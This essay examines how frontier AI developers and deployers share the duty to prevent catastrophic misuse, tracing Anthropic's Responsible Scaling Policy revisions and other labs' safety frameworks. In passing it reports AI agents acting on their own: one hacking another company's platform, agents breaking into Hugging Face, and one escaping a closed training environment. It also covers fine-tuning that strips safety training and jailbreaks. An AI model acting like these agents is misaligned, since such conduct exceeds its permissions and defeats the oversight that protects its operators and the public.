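# Who should prevent catastrophic misuse of AI: frontier developers or the companies that deploy their models

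## The parties, the harms and the meanings of responsibility

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI systems at or near the limit of what the technology can currently do. A few companies, called frontier developers, train these models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many more companies and public bodies use the finished models in products and services such as coding tools, customer service and laboratory software. A deployer is an organization that offers or uses someone else's model without changing it. Most of this use is harmless, but a model that helps a student with microbiology could also help someone make a biological weapon, and a model that repairs software could help someone attack a power grid. Developers and deployers can each help prevent such misuse.

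How should frontier developers and the companies that deploy their models divide the duty to prevent catastrophic misuse? Should people judge a developer by a fixed limit on risk that holds whatever its rivals do, or by comparison with those rivals? Much of the disagreement over both questions is about who controls what between training and harm, and what people mean when they call a company "responsible".

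### From training to harm

The frontier developer chooses the data, trains the model, tests it for dangerous abilities, and decides who gets access and on what terms. It can also train the model to refuse certain requests and add classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers for forbidden content. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency, concentrates on developers because they know most about a model's design and baseline abilities, and because what they do early on lowers the risk in every later application.

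A cloud provider supplies the computers and helps protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft. Some cloud companies also resell access to models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) lists Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure among the platforms through which other firms obtain models. Amazon and Microsoft also train their own models, so the roles overlap.

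Next the model may reach a downstream developer, a company or person that modifies someone else's model, usually by fine-tuning it (training it further on a much smaller set of data). Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. Research that Williams and colleagues review found that it can undo a model's safety training at low cost while leaving most of its abilities intact, and that even harmless, commonly used data can weaken refusals by accident. A firm that adapts a model to medical records might therefore, without noticing, make it more willing to discuss pathogens. Many people can fine-tune a model. By early 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others.

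The deployer builds the product. It writes the model's standing instructions, connects it to tools such as a web browser or a code repository, and chooses its customers. The user decides what to use the product for. A user who wants a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and a way to spread the agent, and NIST notes that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk far more than anything done to a model. A cyberattack, by contrast, can happen entirely on computers, so others have fewer later chances to stop it.

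No party in this chain has full knowledge of it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers know their models' limits and failure modes but cannot tell how customers will use them, while deployers, often smaller and less skilled, adapt the models to the settings where harm occurs. Commercial secrecy stops each party from passing some of what it knows down the chain, and some risks appear only when several parties' components are combined. The paper's typical user is a bank or similar firm that wants the system to behave properly, so the user's knowledge of the intended use is an asset. That knowledge doesn't help prevent misuse, because the only person who knows the purpose has a strong reason to hide it.

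Sources name these roles differently. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act separates providers of models, providers of the systems that contain them, and deployers. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for a firm that adapts a model, while Williams and colleagues count even those who only build software around a model as downstream developers.

### Three routes to a model

When a user reaches a model through the developer's own app or programming interface, every request runs through machines that the developer controls or supervises. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists the many options this gives the developer after release: block particular users, cap the number of answers per hour, filter outputs or switch off features, forbid certain uses, or withdraw the model altogether. A developer can combine these. Filtering suits a dangerous biological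 design, where a single answer may be enough to cause harm, while a cap on volume does more against an operation that depends on thousands of queries.

The second route runs through another company's product, such as a coding assistant that sends its users' requests to a frontier model. Both companies can then intervene, but the deployer knows its customers as separate accounts, while the developer may see only a stream of text from one business client. The developer's bluntest option, cutting off that client, also cuts off everyone who depends on the product. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to agree on such interventions with their customers in advance, and to plan exemptions or fallbacks for users such as emergency services. If a cloud reseller is also involved, who monitors what depends on the contracts between the three parties.

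The third route is through open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Once a copy is on a private machine, the developer cannot see the requests or recall the model. O'Brien and colleagues call their own list of corrections "largely unenforceable" in this case. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, misuse of open-weight models is also harder to trace. Hosting sites can take a model down and cloud companies can close an account, but neither affects copies people have already downloaded. Prevention therefore depends almost entirely on what the developer does before release.

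Williams and colleagues point out, however, that a downstream developer that has the model's weights may be better able to find and fix the risks it has introduced than one that works through an interface. A company that runs an open-weight model inside its own product is also the only party that can watch that product's users, although a determined attacker may download the model and avoid the product.

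### What counts as catastrophic misuse

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model by people to cause mass casualties or comparably severe damage. Writers differ widely on how severe the harm must be to count as a catastrophe. O'Brien and colleagues quote two definitions. One would include an event that leaves an organisation unable to perform one of its main functions. The other, which they adopt, refers to several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. An attack that paralysed one hospital group would meet the first definition but fall far short of the second. "Mass casualties" falls somewhere between the two and does not specify an exact number.

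Intent separates misuse from accidents, such as a medical system recommending a fatal dose, and from cases in which a model acts against its instructions. The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists malicious use separately from malfunctions, which include loss of control over a system. Reed and colleagues cite an incident from July 2026 in which an OpenAI agent hacked another company's platform by itself. That was not misuse, because no person had directed the attack. The distinction affects how duties should be divided, because checking customers' identities does not prevent a model from misbehaving unprompted.

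The boundary between misuse and a model acting on its own is not always clear. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, observes that OpenAI's safety policy treats a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as a concern whether the model does so on someone's orders or on its own. If the person giving the order means to cause mass harm, the case is misuse. Singhal objects that such wording draws attention to the model and away from that person.

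Catastrophic misuse differs from everyday misuse in scale. According to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release carried by the Australian newswire AAP, scammers are increasingly using deepfakes, and intimate images made without consent are also becoming more common. These harms are common and grave for their victims. Companies can study past cases of them and adjust, but with a pandemic agent they need to act before the first case.

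Biological weapons are the most severe case. The central worry is uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of carrying out a harmful task compared with other available means. AAP reports that in 2025 several companies released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop such weapons. Cyberattacks differ in that criminals already use AI for them, and they range from petty theft to disabling critical infrastructure. Defenders use the same skills to find flaws and repair them, so a request to find a weakness in a program often does not show whether the user is an attacker or a defender. According to Singhal, a model cannot independently establish the user's intent beyond what the user types, or the deployer's purpose.

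### Four senses of "responsible"

When people ask who was responsible for a disaster, they may mean several things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) starts from a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and distinguishes causing an event, holding a role with duties attached, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. When the aim is prevention, deciding what duties a role carries first requires asking who has the power to prevent the harm.

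*Having caused the harm.* Porter and colleagues adopt a test on which a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to bring the event about. If an attacker could not have succeeded without a model's help, the attacker, the deployer, the developer and the cloud provider may all be causes, so causation alone does little to settle who should prevent such misuse.

In a forward-looking sense, responsibility falls on those able to prevent the harm. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) propose as a rule in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* that an organisation should take on tasks when it has enough information, capability or opportunity to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the chain. Porter and colleagues add a sensible limit, that the party bearing a duty must be able to fulfil it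 in practice.

A party is *to blame* if it could have acted otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the result, and took less care than it owed to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this sense of responsibility from causation and from merely having an obligation.

Whether a party is *legally liable* depends on the jurisdiction. In English or American negligence law, for example, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm of the kind the duty covers.

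A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows that a party can be responsible in some senses but not in others. An Uber test car with a self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. The driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber's self-driving division faced no charge, yet Porter and colleagues point to well-documented failures to build sufficient protections into the car, and they also cite the company's safety culture. Both the driver and the company helped cause the death, and both could have prevented it, the driver in the last moments and the company over months of design work. Both were arguably to blame. Only the driver, the person nearest to the accident, bore criminal liability, a pattern that writers on the subject call a "liability sink".

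Nobody in that case wanted anyone to die. In a misuse case someone does, and that person deserves most of the blame and the heaviest punishment. But a group planning a biological attack may be anonymous, abroad or indifferent to prison. The attackers can then be clearly to blame and liable for the attack, while a developer or a deployer has the practical ability to prevent it.

### Why one party's duty need not relieve another

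At least where responsibility means blame, a developer and a deployer can both be fully responsible for the same harm, though people often talk as if whatever falls on one comes off the other. Suppose two pharmacists check a prescription in turn and both approve a lethal dose. Either could have stopped it, and both can be fully responsible for the death. The second pharmacist's carelessness does not reduce the first's responsibility, because how responsible each of them is depends on what that person did, controlled and could foresee.

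The presence of another party can still matter indirectly, by changing those facts. A developer with good reason to trust a deployer's screening may foresee less danger than one that knows the deployer does none. When a harm required two separate contributions, each contributor may also be less responsible than someone who caused all of it alone. Compensation is different because a victim's loss is a finite sum that courts can divide, so a larger share for one defendant means a smaller share for the others. Much confusion comes from treating the duty to take care as if it were also a fixed sum to be divided.

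In the case of AI, a developer's duty to train its model to refuse help with pathogens does not reduce any duty a deployer has to notice a customer who keeps asking. Reed and colleagues take a similar view of regulation. They would keep the regulated user of a system primarily responsible, but also consider parties further up the supply chain according to each one's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. They oppose placing the entire burden on any single party, since it would have to answer for things it could neither know nor control. *Regulating AI Agents* points to signs that software suppliers have in some settings pushed risk management onto end users, who lacked the practical control to do it well. But when duties overlap, each party may relax because it expects the other to act.

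### Safety frameworks

Frontier developers set out their own view of their share of responsibility in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which model capabilities call for which protections. A developer names a threshold, such as the point at which a model could significantly help someone with a basic science education make and use a biological weapon, and tests its models against it. When a model comes close to the threshold, the developer tightens security around the weights and adds safeguards against harmful use.

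The first of these policies appeared in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted twelve by December 2025: those of Anthropic (whose version is the Responsible Scaling Policy), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve companies develop models rather than only deploying them.

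The policies differ in content despite their shared label. All twelve describe safeguards on the use of models, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine. Nine also give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. The dangers the policies most often cover include biological weapons and cyberattacks.

California now requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and comply with it, but the developer still writes it. Singhal objects that the same company selects the risks, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own protections suffice, and so decides how much risk everyone else must tolerate. A developer that keeps every promise in its framework could expose the public to more danger than the public would accept, or to less than any of its competitors do.

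## Promises to pause: what developers committed to and what changed

The most demanding commitment a developer can make in a safety framework is a promise to stop. The promise is usually conditional: if a model reaches capability X, the company will have safeguards Y in place or stop until it does. For example, X might be the ability to guide a science graduate through making a pathogen, and Y a set of filters that such a person cannot get around. A company without working filters would have to wait, which gives it a strong commercial reason to build them early.

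How much a promise to pause restrains a company depends on the details. A pause can mean halting training or only delaying release. Delaying release keeps a dangerous model from the public, but an employee could still misuse it or an outsider could steal it. Someone also has to judge whether the model has reached the capability level that triggers the pause, which tests may not settle, and whether the safeguards are good enough. Unless someone independent checks, the company that would lose money by pausing makes both judgements, and it can usually rewrite the promise as well.

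### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections for more capable models. If Anthropic became able to train models that it could not yet protect at the matching level, it promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Anthropic called this perhaps the policy's most notable feature in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting the British government's call for such policies. Anthropic's own staff ran the policy's tests at least every three months, and an employee held the new post of Responsible Scaling Officer.

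Anthropic made one narrow exception for the conduct of other developers. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor whose reckless training of new models was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI would help to stop.

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) kept the promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, but it widened the exception. Anthropic no longer needed an emergency to lower its safeguards. It could do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government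 to regulate.

The trigger also changed. Instead of relying on tests specified in advance, staff had to make the case that a model was still far enough from each threshold. The longest interval between full assessments rose from three months to six. Anthropic attributed some of these changes to its experience in the first year, when it finished one round of tests three days late and left basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability out of some tests. The company judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules.

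Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. In May it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the weapons threat at this level came from large numbers of people gaining unguarded access, which a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets a model past its safeguards) was more likely to cause than a theft. It put ASL-3 protections into effect the same month, at what it considered reasonable cost and without having to pause.

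### What the promise achieved, and why Anthropic wanted to replace it

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite of its policy. He credits the old policy with making the company's models harder to misuse for chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been. Anthropic (2026) cites the same success in announcing the rewrite, saying that it built increasingly accurate classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard.

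Karnofsky says that besides building the classifiers, teams across Anthropic had to fit them into live systems, keep them fast and cheap, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decide who should be exempt. They also had to work with the partners that serve Anthropic's models on other platforms to make sure they ran the same classifiers. Busy people cooperated because the goal was public and had the leadership's backing. The developer's promise thus also shaped the protections on other companies' services, which matters for how duties are divided along the supply chain. Karnofsky is nonetheless unsure whether strong protection on this one narrow subject deserved so much of the company's effort.

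OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar frameworks within months, and Anthropic says the ideas behind them influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

The promise worked less well as a warning to others. Its designers had hoped that a company crossing a threshold would have evidence strong enough to persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, Anthropic found what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". It cannot make a strong case that the risk is either low or high, because its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, but passing them doesn't establish that a novice could produce a weapon. Laboratory trials with people might settle the matter, but the one Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end. More than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3,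 Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused then would have had trouble explaining to others why they should pause too.

Karnofsky also complained that the old policy made it harder to be honest, because finding that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have forced Anthropic into a long and costly halt. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, but did not think staff had actually made unreasonable decisions.

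On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like, so it published a report on the model's sabotage risk as a precaution. Two weeks later, it abolished that threshold. According to Williams and Freund, the new policy kept only the higher of the two research thresholds, along with the measure Anthropic had already been using for that higher threshold.

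The pressure Karnofsky describes is a good reason to distrust a company's assessment of itself, but a weaker reason to give up the duty to stop. The pressure arises because the company that makes the assessment also bears the consequences of the result. An independent assessor could relieve it while leaving the duty to stop in place. Anthropic partly agrees, writing in its new policy that outside bodies should ideally judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers, but no outside body has that job yet.

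Some of the later safeguards may also have been impossible to achieve. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which has judged that its own highest security level, designed to resist the most capable state attackers, is not currently possible. Karnofsky thought that meeting the old policy's higher levels in time would have meant stopping or nearly stopping development, perhaps for years.

### Version 3.0

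On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in which it no longer promises to stop whenever it cannot keep risk acceptably low. The company now separates what it plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry recommendations. Its stated reason is that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. It still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on how far competitors have got and how well they protect their models.

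The two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons show how the separation works.

| | Weapons of known kinds | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | The model significantly helps, for example, a moderately funded team with expert support to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |
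| **Anthropic's own plan** | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections: classifiers, controlled exemptions for trusted users, continual searches for jailbreaks, and security controls | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of request; identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them |
| **Recommendation for all frontier developers** | Make a strong argument that neither the product nor stolen weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Make the same argument for well-funded and well-staffed attackers, which probably requires security close to RAND's level 4 |

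For known kinds of weapons, Anthropic's plan for its own models is close to what it recommends for every developer. It expects to keep meeting that recommendation, although it offers no guarantee against attackers who adapt. It states no such expectation for novel weapons, where its plan falls well short of the recommendation. ASL-3 protections are meant to stop attackers with modest skills and resources, while RAND's level 4 is meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. Advice to policymakers may help a country prepare for an attack, but it doesn't make the model harder to misuse. Anthropic could therefore follow its policy and still release a model that helps an expert team design a new pathogen, without the protections it believes every developer of such a model should have.

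Williams and Freund point out that the policy also leaves unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to carry out its own plan. They add that the policy no longer mentions radiological or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks, which had been listed only as a capability under assessment. Anthropic gave no reason for these removals, and the policy now has no threshold for one of the main forms of catastrophic misuse.

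### Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic replaced its general promise to stop with new duties to publish. Every three to six months, it must issue a Risk Report covering all its publicly available models, plus any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. Rules that apply only when a model is released would miss those internal models. In each report, Anthropic must describe how people might misuse the models, how the models might cause harm themselves, what protections are in place and how much risk remains, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

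The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a report is adequate and whether development goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report. The company may therefore declare that AI poses an unacceptable risk to the world and still continue development, provided that it explains its decision and gets the required approvals.

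Anthropic must get outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model (one that could dramatically speed up AI research) and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge the conclusions. But Anthropic has invited review before it had to. METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in the first Risk Report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small. The review was a public check on the company's reasoning, but reviewers under this policy can criticise a release without being able to block it.

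The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment (making models behave as intended) and public policy. Anthropic calls these goals "ambitious, yet achievable" but doesn't treat them as firm commitments. Karnofsky defends them by arguing that people work harder towards a target they might hit, whereas the old policy's higher levels were so remote that nobody knew where to begin.

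One of Anthropic's goals bears directly on misuse. By 1 January 2027, the company aimed to build an internal system that could find jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers as well as the combined participants in its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding such flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. This is some evidence that a goal can produce results without the threat of a pause. However, Anthropic chose the goal, designed the comparison and graded the result, and it had already been moderately confident of success when it set the goal. A goal that conflicts with a product launch will be a harder test.

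### Was it a broken promise?

Many people outside the company thought that Anthropic had gone back on its word. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, makes this criticism most fully. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change openly and in advance, and doesn't want it to pause merely because it once said it would. But Mowshowitz objects that people relied on the promise when deciding whether to join or support the company, and that breaking it makes later promises, from Anthropic or anyone else, harder to believe. Mowshowitz sees what remains as statements of intent.

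How much changed depends on how firm the promise was. Mowshowitz quotes a public exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, who works at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, another critic, reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said the company would pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

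Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, was not surprised, because he had never trusted the policy. He said that AI companies, as a rule, promise to do expensive, safe things later and then back out when the time comes, and he could recall only one partial exception. He was relying on memory rather than a count of cases, and he left out the expensive ASL-3 protections that Anthropic did deliver. Unlike a pause, however, those protections did not require Anthropic to fall behind its competitors.

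Anthropic's defenders reply that the policy always allowed for revision and contained exceptions. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied that it had made a U-turn. Hubinger maintains that the comment described where the policy's lines were and did not predict that they would never move. Drake Thomas, an employee who prefers the new version, nevertheless thinks that the first policy's wording and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments look far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement and deserves criticism.

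The exceptions are a poor defence. Both covered cases in which another developer was already acting dangerously or was about to. In version 3.0 Anthropic feared a future in which one company paused while others continued without strong protections, but it wrote that this had not yet happened. It therefore changed the rule, as its own terms allowed, instead of using an exception, and did so before the rule could require any sacrifice. On a literal reading Anthropic kept its word, but people had valued the promise because it would apply even when stopping would hurt the company. A promise that Anthropic could cancel just before that point gave them very little assurance. Habryka's position seems the most reasonable. He holds that the old policy was unworkable, that Anthropic was right to abandon it, and that people should still hold the company to account for having made the promise.

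The dispute also matters for regulation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argued that Anthropic had used these commitments to make the case for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. Thomas replied that the aim had been to show that such commitments worked so that lawmakers would adopt them. Both accounts could be true, since legislators may also treat a promise meant as a model for a law as a reason to wait.

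Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, at first viewed the new policy negatively but came to view it more favourably. They consider three courses Anthropic could have taken. It could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would have made it lose its lead and its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, but that would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why, and offered something else. They prefer the last course because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

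Their comparison is a little generous to the course Anthropic took. Version 3.0 also lets the company justify a release by arguing that its models add little to the existing danger, so the temptation remains, but Anthropic must now set out the argument in a Risk Report and get the board and the Trust to approve it. Williams and Freund do think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the release won't have the same effect. They also suggest modest promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval for every model above a certain capability.

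### The threshold of November 2026

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in its first five months. Version 3.1, in April, stated explicitly that the company can pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, of 26 May, rewrote the threshold for novel weapons. The test is now whether a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps some hundreds. The threshold covers weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, whereas version 3.0 referred to damage far beyond that.

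Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the policy doesn't require a pause, which leaves that decision entirely to Anthropic. This version took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

Version 3.4 also redefined the threshold for automated research. Anthropic reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation. The company must "observe or expect" the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling means making two normal years of progress in one. If better methods and more computing power normally make training nine times more effective over a year, doubled speed would make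 it 81 times more effective. The threshold matters for misuse because at that pace a model could acquire dangerous abilities in biology before anyone had built the safeguards for them.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) traces how the company arrived at this statement in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had written only that it might meet it imminently. It based its determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before the amendment, it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was not certain. The two positions are compatible because the assessment was about a single model, while the determination was about the direction of the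 company's research.

Outside evidence suggests that the judgement was close. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, the figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. Zinner also reports that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

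Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would publish more, but it did not announce a pause. Its policy at this threshold is to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, test its models' alignment systematically, and report on all of this, subject to outside review. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer at this point should be able to make a strong case that not even a state-backed team or its own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard by itself.

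This is close to the situation for which the old promise existed. Version 3.0 took its test for this threshold from the earlier policy's top research threshold, and Karnofsky believed that declaring a model over that line would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down. Later changes to the definition made the two tests different, so nobody can say for certain that the old policy would have stopped the company in November, but the new one did not. The first policy's designers had imagined such an event as a public alarm. Instead, the determination appeared in a financial document, and Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

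The provisions for outside review are also uncertain. Review is compulsory when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold. Anthropic says that it has met the threshold but doesn't attribute this to any existing model, so it is unclear whether the duty now applies. Redaction is already a practical problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the support for them on trust. This is awkward for a policy that offers transparency in place of a promise to stop.

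### Stopping terms at other developers

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would treat Anthropic's change as permission to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. The 2025 versions of the frameworks at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI differ considerably in what they require each company to stop.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys one. A model at the "Critical" level could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too. It promises to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. An internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. The promise to halt is now firmer, as written,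 than Anthropic's, but it applies only at a level of danger well above the one at which a model first becomes useful to an attacker.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 focuses on release. Once a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels for misuse, an internal governance body must accept a written argument for the model's safety before it becomes generally available. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 required the company to withhold a model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. Meta had to stop development if the model would uniquely enable such an attack and the company could not reduce the danger. A model that only matched what attackers could get elsewhere would not trigger the requirement to stop.

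xAI's framework of August 2025 used a different kind of test. The company would accept a model for deployment if it answered fewer than one in twenty requests from a restricted set on subjects such as biological weapons. That measures how often the model refuses, whatever it is capable of, so the required protection does not rise as the model becomes more dangerous. A five per cent failure rate may be tolerable when the answers are of little use to an attacker, but much less so when a single answer could supply a missing step. At all four companies, as at Anthropic, the developer itself decides whether it has met its conditions for going ahead.

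## Does one developer's pause make the world safer?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it had come to believe that stopping alone could leave the world less safe. It argues that the total risk of catastrophe depends on what every developer does, and that if one paused, others would carry on. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and "advance the public benefit", which presumably includes its influence over governments and other developers. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, in which each party does what seems sensible for itself and together they produce a result that none of them wants.

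### The premises

Total risk depends on every developer, but how their risks combine varies with the kind of misuse. A patient attacker who wants help with a pathogen needs only one model that will give it, so the worst-protected capable model largely determines the danger, and a careful company's pause achieves little. Other risks add up across companies, because each one that holds the weights of a dangerous model gives thieves another target and employs people who might misuse it. If a developer never trains such a model, thieves have one fewer target, whatever its rivals do.

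The evidence is mixed on whether rivals would carry on if one developer paused. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, thought some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a lone pause as an opportunity. He also did not believe a safety framework would lead any frontier developer to slow down significantly by itself. OpenAI has since come close to providing a counterexample. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane,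 OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that the company will slow or stop again if it cannot make a system safe enough, and that its framework requires this.

A frontier developer can therefore stop for a while without any agreement. But OpenAI stopped after accidents, and it was still among the leading developers in late November. Karnofsky, by contrast, was considering pauses that might last for years. The harm to OpenAI's competitive position also suggests that its rivals kept going, as Anthropic's argument implies they would.

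Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes a common comparison between the companies' position and a prisoner's dilemma. In that game both players would rather stop together than race together, yet each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore have a reason to sign a binding agreement to stop. Karnofsky strongly rejects the comparison for the present industry, because he thinks some companies would welcome the chance to race ahead. If he is right, offering those companies an agreement will not be enough, and someone will have to impose the stop.

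Anthropic's claim that the least careful developers would "set the pace" could be about capability or about protection. A careless developer that trails the leaders cannot set the pace of capability until it catches up. If the leader pauses, the frontier stands still until the nearest rival reaches it, and that rival may slow down too, because followers learn from a leader's products and published research. Anthropic and OpenAI both act as if information about their progress helps competitors. Anthropic kept evidence out of METR's public assessment for that reason. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hesitated before publishing measurements that show competitors where the company stands, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A pause by the company in second or third place would not hold back the frontier or slow the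 leader's rivals in this way. As for protection, an attacker who can choose among developers faces only the weakest safeguards available, with or without a pause.

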